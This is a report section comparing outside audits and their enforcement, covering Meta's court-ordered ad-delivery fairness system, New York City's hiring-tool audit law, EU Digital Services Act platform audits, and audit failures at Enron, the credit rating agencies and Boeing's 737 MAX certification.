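An impression is one showing of an ad to one person. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has recently seen an ad on Meta's platforms. People who saw more ads of any kind in the past 30 days count for more. If women make up half of the eligible audience but get 10% of an ad's impressions, the variance is 40%, because Meta would have to move 40% of the impressions from men to women to match the eligible audience.

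*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how VRS makes the correction. As an ad runs, Meta counts its impressions by sex and by estimated race, which it infers from surnames and ZIP codes. It adds random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy. If a group is getting too few impressions, a machine learning model can raise the ad's bid for some users. The model receives the latest variance measurement and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's race or sex. It learns through trial and error which adjustments reduce the gap.

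Bogen, by then at Meta, is one of the paper's twelve authors, though not one of the seven engineers it credits with equal contributions. She co-authored both the audit that measured the skew and the paper on the system Meta built to reduce it.

Meta and the Justice Department agreed on numerical targets in January 2023. The table gives the minimum share of housing ads that had to stay within each variance limit.

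| Variance limit | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

An outside reviewer had to check Meta's figures every four months. Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, but the Justice Department had to consent, and the court would choose if the two sides could not agree. If Guidehouse could not confirm that Meta had met the targets, Meta had to explain why and set out a remedy. After two failures in a row, the government could start a dispute process that might end in court. The settlement included a version of each of the four things Bogen calls for, although it covered only one product in one country and lasted four years.

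The U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*, lists five Guidehouse reports from June 2023 to October 2024. Guidehouse only recalculated the variance from totals that Meta supplied and compared the results with Meta's own and with the targets. It did not run test ads or have direct access to Meta's internal data, so it had little way to tell whether the totals were right. The settlement let Guidehouse ask for more information, but if Meta refused and talks failed, Meta and the government had to take the dispute to court.

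### What independent tests of the system found

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran test ads, which Guidehouse had not done. They bought 36 pairs of identical ads, at $20 per ad, and declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches VRS on. The ads were for things like golf, hair products and university courses, because Meta may reject an undeclared housing ad.

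VRS did what the settlement required. In all 18 pairs that tested for race, the variance by race was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it, including 15 pairs where it was below 5% with VRS. Variance by sex was mostly low even without VRS. Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with VRS. This method almost guarantees that VRS will look good, but a separate estimate, based on how many people on their lists had Meta accounts, was nearly the same.

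The benefit to users was less clear. Ads with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12% more. With a hair product ad that Facebook would otherwise have shown disproportionately to Black women, VRS usually reduced the disparity by showing the ad to fewer people in both groups, an odd result for a system meant to widen access to housing. It was also avoidable, because when the researchers divided the budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women and ran a separate campaign for each, they generally reached more people in every group than VRS did, at lower cost.

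The targets were part of the problem. They count impressions rather than people, so an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced if half of the eligible audience were women. They also give every ad above the minimum size the same weight. Using a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, Imana and colleagues showed that Meta could meet the 81% target for race without correcting the largest 19% of ads, which accounted for about 79% of all impressions. There is no evidence that Meta did this, but a company that did would still pass Guidehouse's check.

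*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) describes how Meta volunteered to extend VRS to job and credit ads, although the settlement covered only housing. This allows a rare comparison between a legal duty and a promise. Meta (2023) gave the same goal for all three types of ad, which was that the people who saw an ad should more closely reflect its eligible audience. Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad under each label. Without VRS, 60–65% of its audience was Black. That share fell to 43–44% when the ad was declared as a housing ad, close to the estimated 42% of the eligible audience. It fell only to 55–60% when the ad was declared as a job or credit ad, and the variance stayed above the 10% limit for housing.

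The researchers used only one ad for this comparison, with three audiences, so the exact numbers may not hold for other ads. But the company, the ad and the correction system were the same, and the correction was much weaker where no court could enforce a target. This is better evidence for mandatory fixes than the settlement itself, which cannot show what Meta would have done without it.

### After the settlement's term

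The court was to oversee the settlement until June 27, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. The settlement required Meta to run VRS, meet the targets and submit to outside review only during that term. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced an extension or said whether VRS is still running. In September 2026, Meta's help page for advertisers still covered rejected housing, job and financial ads as a special category, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to such pages. But Meta could keep the category and its targeting rules while weakening or switching off the correction to delivery.

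Outsiders wouldn't need Meta's permission to check whether the skew has returned. Repeating Imana and colleagues' 36 pairs of ads would cost up to $1,440 in advertising. But the settlement has expired, so it would no longer oblige Meta to correct any skew they found.

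## Audits required by law in New York City and the European Union

Meta's outside reviews came from a settlement with one company and ended when the settlement did, whereas New York City and the European Union have written audits into permanent law. New York's Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, covers employers that use automated hiring tools. The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms and search engines. Both laws require the company to hire an outside auditor every year and publish the results, but only the EU law requires it to respond if the results are bad.

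### What New York employers must measure and publish

In New York City, an employer may use an automated tool to choose people for jobs or promotions only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and notify applicants that it uses the tool. These duties fall on the employer, not the software company that built the tool, because the city has little power over companies based elsewhere, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). The law took effect in July 2023, after two delays.

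The auditor calculates how often the tool selects applicants of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The main result is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group.

Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 300 of the men and 200 of the women. The selection rate is 30% for men and 25% for women, so the women's impact ratio is 25 ÷ 30, or 0.83. If the tool gives scores instead of choosing people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

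US agencies that enforce employment law generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not a legal limit. The women's ratio of 0.83 is just above 0.8.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) points out that the law doesn't require an employer to repair or stop using a tool that does badly in its audit. If the women's ratio were 0.5, the employer could publish that number and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The city can fine an employer $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but only for failing to do the audit, publish the results or give notice. The law's supporters expected pressure from applicants and bad publicity to make employers fix or drop such tools.

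According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also leave a lot to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### How many employers published an audit

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students search for audits as a job applicant might. The students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

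Some of the 95% may have been complying with the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other factors. An employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview 45% is exempt, but would have to get the tool audited if it reversed those weights. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

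An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers itself exempt, never hired an auditor, or is hiding the result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Their sample consisted mostly of employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so the numbers could differ for other kinds of work, such as warehouse jobs.

Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But people in the auditing business told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. That decision may be sensible, because a low ratio on a client's website could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant sue, while the city's fine for not posting would be at most $547,500 a year if a violation counts once per day.

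Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected a larger set of 116 audits from 44 reports, covering the period up to early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. Many employers and software companies therefore published a poor result, and Local Law 144 required nothing more of them. The researchers found a 2024 successor to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Even for those 13, the reports did not identify versions of the tools, so it was hard to tell whether a tool had improved.

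Many of the ratios are also unreliable because applicants often do not state their race or sex. Suppose another 200 applicants in the example above left the question about sex blank. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 200 out of 1,000, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.83 to 0.67. If the tool advanced them all, the ratio would rise to 1.33. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Where an audit disclosed the number missing, they did this calculation for each group and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

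When there are too few records of real applicants, the rules allow auditors to use test data instead, and 16% of the reports did so. In some of these audits, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the results did not measure how the tool treats people.

### What the auditors and the state found

Groves, who later led the study of assurance practitioners, and her colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors liked the law's aims but did not think it worked well. Those who knew how the city had drafted the law said software companies and large employers had lobbied for its narrow definition of which tools it covers.

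The auditors' most common practical problem was getting data. The employer had to commission the audit, but the software company often held the records and had no duty to hand them over. One auditor said the guidance on sampling was so loose that someone acting in bad faith could easily choose rows "that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no record of applicants' sex and assumed that half were women. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit and called it independent.

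One auditor said the law had led clients to think about responsible AI and to document their systems. Some clients gave the auditor full access to their data after seeing a bad first result. But the interviewees disagreed about whether an independent auditor may also advise a client on how to fix a fault, and the law did not require auditors to give this advice or clients to fix the fault.

The city did little to enforce even the duty to publish. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller released a review that called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem among 32 companies. State auditors found 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC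 Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, said that the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. The students had the same trouble with null compliance.

The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Employers hire DCI for these audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees.

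### Was the law too narrow?

The Center for Democracy and Technology blames the law's narrow scope for its failure to change what employers do. The studies confirm that the scope was narrow, but not that this was the main fault. If the law had covered every hiring tool in the city, employers would have published many more audits, but those with ratios below 0.8 could still have carried on as before, and the city would still have waited for complaints.

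The law did change some employers' behavior. One told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City to comply. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported a similar reaction among other employers. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because the law requires no audit of human recruiters, who may be more biased than the software they replace.

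### How the EU's platform audits work

The Digital Services Act imposes its heaviest duties on services that about 45 million people, or a tenth of the EU's population, use each month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, names Meta, X, TikTok, AliExpress, Booking.com and Pornhub among the companies covered. Each must assess and take steps to reduce the "systemic risks" that its service creates, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children and elections. Each must also pay for an independent auditor to check every year whether it has met these and its other duties under the Act.

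For each duty, the auditor can give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion can give a "disclaimer of opinion" and explain why. If the overall opinion is anything less than positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable for them.

Under Article 37 of the Act, the company then has one month to adopt an *audit implementation report* setting out how it will carry out the recommendations. If it rejects any, it must justify the refusal and describe what it has done instead to address the fault. It must publish the audit report and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit.

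A company can therefore refuse its auditor's advice as long as it gives reasons. But the European Commission, the EU's executive, can investigate the fault itself. If it finds a breach of the Act, it can order the company to change its practices and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with sales of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, roughly a thousand times the yearly maximum in New York. The company can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments before the Commission makes its final decision.

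### What the first platform audits found

The first round of audits covered 19 services, and the reports came out in late 2024. All but one contained negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, written by staff at the auditing firm KPMG. This suggests that the auditors were fairly strict. But Albert (2025) found in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that only X got a negative conclusion on the Act's central duties, assessing and reducing systemic risks. The other companies' failures must have concerned other duties.

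Albert, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, blames vague benchmarks. Nobody had settled what a good assessment of risks to public debate, for example, would look like, so most auditors checked whether the company had a documented process and whether its paperwork listed a remedy for each risk.

For example, a company must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a "critical impact". The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do these assessments. They did not name a feature that should have been assessed, because that would have required deciding what counts as critical. If a company follows this advice, its own policies will supply much of the standard for its next audit.

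Auditors issued disclaimers on systemic risk for four services (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) because the Commission was already investigating them. An association of auditing firms had recommended this approach because the Commission might have evidence that the auditors had not seen. The firms also had reason to fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. These concerns are real, but the disclaimers left the public without an independent judgment of the companies that most needed one. An auditor could still report what it had found and note that the Commission might know more.

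### How X and Pornhub answered their auditors

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did not follow the association's advice. It gave X negative conclusions on systemic risk even though the Commission had been investigating the company since December 2023. FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommendation system, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X said it had a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but did not give it to FTI. X also leaves up some borderline posts but shows them to fewer people. It had counted this policy only as a safeguard, and FTI said X should also have considered the risk of leaving the posts up.

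In its implementation report, X refused to carry out the recommendations on systemic risk. It said that the Commission was still investigating, that the law was unclear, and that the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI. The last point is fair, but it doesn't explain why X couldn't do a missing assessment in the meantime.

X then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the auditors' association. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. The Act does not require a company to keep the same auditor, and some other EU rules require periodic changes to protect auditors' independence. Still, X's change produced a report with fewer unwelcome findings. Albert found that only X and AliExpress had switched auditors, out of the 19 services that had been through two rounds by then.

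Companies can easily change auditors because they choose and pay them. The Act forbids fees that depend on the result and restricts the other work an auditor can do for the same client, but it cannot stop auditors from hoping to be hired again the next year. A randomized trial in India, described in a later section, measured how much this kind of payment can distort an audit. Three firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 audits, so they are the obvious choice for a company that wants a cautious auditor.

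The second round, in late 2025, covered 23 services, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Liberties, a civil liberties group, compared the companies' first two sets of risk assessments and found "no meaningful evolution" in how they dealt with threats to public debate and elections.

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviews the third-round reports available by December 1, 2026, when some were still unpublished. Pornhub had again refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites. FTI, which also audits Pornhub, rejected this argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

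### What platforms have changed

There is better evidence that companies' reports have changed. In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on protecting children online, and most companies now compare their practices with them, which they had not done in the previous round. Snapchat added two risks to its assessment, children under 13 using the service and criminals recruiting children through it. Meta said it had "fully integrated" the guidelines. This suggests that part of the benchmark problem is fixable, since companies and auditors start using a specific standard once the regulator writes one. But as Scott and Jahangir point out, the reports do not establish whether the companies are keeping users safe.

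The clearest changes to the services followed action by the Commission. In 2024, TikTok withdrew from the EU a program that rewarded people for watching videos. It had launched the program without first assessing the risks, and the Commission had opened a case. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency rules. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the rules on transparency and researchers' access to data and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

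The Commission began investigating X almost a year before the first audit reports came out, and it had also acted on TikTok's program by then, so the audits did not start either case. The Commission bases a fine on its own findings, although an audit can add to the evidence.

The same month, the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to stop the sale of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products. Stan (2026) reported in *AliExpress fine* that this was the Commission's largest penalty under the Act so far. AliExpress's first auditor had declined to give an opinion on systemic risk. In November, the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding against TikTok. Temu also faces a preliminary finding, over illegal products, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*.

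The auditors may have prompted many smaller fixes, especially to internal policies and records, which most of their recommendations on systemic risk addressed. But X and Pornhub did not give way when they disagreed with their auditors on something important.

### Why the two laws had different results

| | New York City | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the law applies | The employer | The European Commission |
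| What the auditor checks | Impact ratios by sex and race | Compliance with the Act |
| What counts as failing | Nothing | A negative opinion |
| Duty after a bad result | Publish it | Carry out the recommendations or justify refusing |
| Who looks for violations | A city department that relies on complaints | The Commission, through its own investigations |
| Maximum fine | $1,500 per violation per day | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

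The first row probably explains most of the difference in how many companies published audits. The Commission names the services that need an audit, so anyone can tell which reports are missing, while a New York employer can exempt itself without telling anyone. A company that objects to being named by the Commission has to go to court, as Amazon and Zalando did. Both lost in the EU's General Court and have appealed.

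New York specified what auditors must calculate but not what result counts as passing. The EU requires auditors to decide whether a company has passed, but it gave them little to measure on systemic risk. Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum impact ratio for New York, even if any number would be somewhat arbitrary. With a minimum of 0.8, more than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected would have included a failure, and the city could have required repairs.

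The EU's requirement that companies answer their auditors has made disagreements easier to see. X had to state publicly that it was rejecting FTI's recommendations, whereas a New York employer can set aside an unfavorable audit without saying so publicly. But the EU still depends on the Commission to decide who is right. Experience in both places supports the conclusion of *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), reached before either set of audits began, that audits alone were unlikely to hold companies accountable.

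The comparison isn't entirely fair to New York, because the Commission supervises a few dozen famous companies that journalists and researchers already watch closely, while the city has thousands of employers to check and little power over the companies that make the software those employers use. Copying the EU's rules would not give the city department the Commission's staff or authority.

In August 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines, so the EU's audit rules will soon apply to it. OpenAI will have to hire an auditor for ChatGPT every year and respond to the auditor's recommendations. The auditor will have to judge how well OpenAI has handled systemic risks, and most of the first platform auditors were reluctant to give a negative opinion on that subject.

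## Third-party checks in finance and aviation

Bogen gave Rubio-Licht no examples of how outside assessment fell short in finance and aviation. The best-known cases that fit her remark are Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 even though its auditor had approved its accounts; the mortgage bonds that credit rating agencies rated very safe before the 2008 financial crisis; and the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice in its first two years of passenger service. At both Enron's auditor and Boeing, someone whose job was to check had raised the problem long before the disaster.

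### How Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts

A US public company must publish accounts that an independent accounting firm has examined. Enron's auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world.

Enron made its results look better by trading with partnerships that its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran. Suppose Enron owned a $50 million stake in a power plant. It could sell the stake to a partnership for $70 million just before the end of a quarter, report a $20 million profit, and buy the stake back later. This worked because accounting rules treated such a partnership as a separate business if outside investors supplied at least 3% of its capital and met a few other conditions.

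In February 2002, a committee of Enron's board reported that Enron had bought back the assets in five of seven such sales, sometimes within months, and that the partnerships had profited every time, even when the assets seemed to have lost value. The deals had inflated Enron's earnings by almost $1 billion in a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*. The committee also said that Andersen had failed to tell the board about its concerns over Enron's controls on the deals.

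Andersen had a lot to lose by objecting. In 2000, Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Andersen partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, and decided to do so. An email about the meeting mentioned both their worries about the partnerships and the possibility that fees could reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, an in-house accounting specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's methods. A month after the meeting, Andersen removed him from the account after Enron complained about him.

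In its reply to the board's report, Andersen (2002) said that Enron's executives and directors had made the decisions that ruined the company and were trying to shift the blame. They were trying to shift it, and the directors had an obvious interest in doing so, but that doesn't excuse an auditor for approving the accounts.

The problem may not have extended to the whole firm. *The effect of SOX on audit quality* compared 20 of Andersen's city offices with their large competitors on how cautiously clients' accounts treated good and bad news. The accounts of Andersen's clients were less cautious at only 6 of the 20 offices, which is roughly what one would expect if the trouble came from particular offices and their relations with particular clients.

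Of Bogen's four requirements, Enron's case most clearly lacked a working reporting channel and a clear allocation of responsibilities. Andersen's doubts did not reach the people who could have overruled Enron's managers, and those managers had too much influence over the audit. There were measurement standards, though the 3% rule was a poor one. Andersen also had a power that AI testers lack, because it could have refused to approve the accounts until Enron corrected them. It didn't use that power, most likely because Enron was paying it so much, and none of the four requirements directly addresses that problem.

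### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

According to *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), the main checks on US auditors before 2002 were state licensing and lightly enforced self-regulation. A part-time oversight board had existed since 1978, but the audit firms dominated it and it had little authority.

Congress replaced this arrangement in July 2002 with the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. The Act made four changes that bear on Bogen's list:

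- **An oversight board.** The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets auditing standards and inspects audit firms, every year if they have more than 100 public clients and at least every three years otherwise. It can fine a firm or ban it from auditing public companies.
- **Limits on consulting.** An audit firm may not sell an audit client bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems, or several other services.
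- **A new client.** A committee of independent directors, instead of the company's managers, hires, pays and oversees the auditor. The auditor must tell this committee about any alternative accounting treatments it has discussed with the managers.
- **Personal responsibility.** The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify each annual and quarterly report. Willfully certifying a false one can lead to 20 years in prison.

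The Act therefore created a reporting channel and assigned responsibilities. It also gave audit firms an unusual incentive to fix their own faults. The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret for 12 months, then publishes them if the firm has not addressed them to the board's satisfaction. It published such criticisms of one firm in March (PCAOB, 2026).

The Act does not impose a comparable duty on the companies that the firms audit. A company must disclose serious weaknesses in its internal controls, the procedures that prevent theft and false entries, but Coates and Srinivasan point out that it does not have to fix them. They nevertheless conclude that disclosure, combined with market pressure, led to significant changes in these controls. This is evidence that mandatory fixes are not always necessary. Disclosure had little visible effect under New York's hiring law,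 but job applicants who read about a low impact ratio have less leverage than shareholders who read about weak controls, because applicants usually need the job and shareholders can sell their shares or sue.

The Act's costs fell disproportionately on smaller companies, which supports the Center for Democracy and Technology's concern about regulatory moats. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted companies with a market value below $75 million from having an auditor attest to their controls.

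### Did audits improve?

Consulting and other non-audit work fell from almost 51% of the fees that audit clients paid their auditors in 2002 to about 21% in 2005. The Act was not the only reason, because four of the five largest firms had already separated their consulting businesses. After reviewing more than 120 studies, Coates and Srinivasan found that the quality of financial reporting seemed to have risen. But they found only weak evidence that the Act was the cause, because too much else had changed at the same time, including the stock exchanges' rules.

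Research on inspections is more convincing, and it shows that auditors did better work when someone checked it. Some foreign governments barred the PCAOB from inspecting their auditors, even those whose clients sold shares in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* compared these auditors with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect. The two groups looked alike before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. Defond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that firms responded to reports of more faults in their internal control audits by giving more clients adverse opinions.

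The PCAOB's recent inspection results are so good that they are hard to interpret. The table shows the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, as Ho and Flook (2026) reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
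| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, is skeptical. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have lowered the four largest firms' combined rate from 20% to between 14% and 17%, rather than to the actual 8%. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings that inspectors had proposed. He admits that this is speculation, and the drafts that could confirm or refute it are confidential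 by law.

Even if he is wrong, it is a problem that outsiders cannot tell whether audits have improved or the inspector has become weaker. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues proposed for AI, modeled on the PCAOB, could leave the public with the same uncertainty after a change of government.

A faulty audit also doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts are false. Only one of the 312 audits in the 2025 inspections led a company to correct its published accounts, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*. The center represents the audit industry, and its figure cannot include errors that nobody has found, but it suggests that a 34% fault rate does not mean a 34% chance of another scandal like Enron's.

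### Credit ratings before 2008

In the years before the 2008 crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into bonds and paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate them. The banks divided each bundle into slices, so that the riskiest slices took the first losses and the safest lost money only if a great many borrowers defaulted. The agencies gave many of the safest slices their highest rating, triple-A. Their models badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the country and borrowers everywhere would default together.

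The bank that issued a bond chose which agency rated it and could switch to another if it expected a better rating there. This gave the agencies a reason not to look too hard for flaws in their models. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

Credit ratings lacked, above all, a sound measurement standard, since a triple-A mortgage bond turned out to be much riskier than a triple-A corporate bond. It was also unclear how responsible the agencies were for their ratings, which they had long defended in court as mere opinions. In 2010, Congress required the agencies to define their rating symbols and use them consistently, and it created an office at the SEC to examine them every year. It also told the SEC to study whether someone other than the issuer should assign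 the rater. The SEC did the study but did not adopt such a system, so issuers generally still choose and pay their raters.

### How Boeing employees certified Boeing's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before US airlines can carry passengers in it. It has never had enough engineers to check every part itself, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to do part of the work on its behalf. For the 737 MAX, the process was roughly as follows:

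1. Boeing proposed how it would show that each system met the FAA's rules.
2. The FAA decided which of these checks to keep and which to delegate.
3. Boeing's engineers ran the tests and analyses. For delegated checks, other Boeing employees then decided, in the FAA's name, whether the system complied.
4. The FAA supervised these delegates and issued the certificate.

The FAA used to appoint these delegates itself, and they reported directly to it. Under a program Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected the delegates, and they reported to Boeing managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked under the program, while the FAA office that supervised them had about 40 staff.

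This gave the delegates excellent access and expertise. It also made them depend on Boeing for pay and promotion while they decided whether its designs were acceptable.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

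If each sensor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and they fail independently, the chance of both failing in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. Software that compared them could switch itself off when they disagreed, but MCAS did not compare them and would act on a single bad reading.

On October 28, 2018, a faulty reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot traveling in the flight deck told the crew to cut power to the part that MCAS was moving. The captain recorded several of the warnings in the maintenance log but not the use of the cutoff switches, so the next day's crew didn't know about it when MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, another faulty reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed after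 six minutes, killing all 157 people on board. These details come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

### What Boeing's delegates knew

The committee found that Boeing had learned of the danger years earlier. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within 4 seconds. At least four of the delegates knew about the test, but none told the FAA. In 2015, another delegate asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing went ahead with the single-sensor design.

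Boeing also had a financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. If the FAA had required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft. In 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know that Boeing had made the system much more powerful. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA, although a jury later acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud.

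In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who answered said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists a "culture of concealment" among the five main themes of the committee's report. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, but other inquiries support its account. An international panel of aviation authorities heard of undue pressure on the delegates, and the Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash.

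The missing requirements were again a reporting channel and a clear allocation of responsibilities. The delegates were supposed to be the channel, but they worked for the company whose faults they had to report. The FAA did have the power to order a fix, but that power helps only if the regulator is willing to use it in time. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that an unrepaired MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, and Boeing then had to redesign MCAS to use both sensors before the aircraft could return to service.

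Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee thought this showed that the rules themselves were flawed, because a "compliant airplane" had crashed twice in less than five months.

### What changed after 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but changed its terms. Manufacturers must now give the FAA information about safety-critical systems, including any that can act on the flight controls without the pilot. The FAA must approve each delegate individually, and it must check the assumptions about pilots' reactions before delegating approval of a critical design feature. The Act also forbids a manufacturer's supervisors from interfering with delegates' work. These changes supply much of the missing reporting channel and clarify responsibilities.

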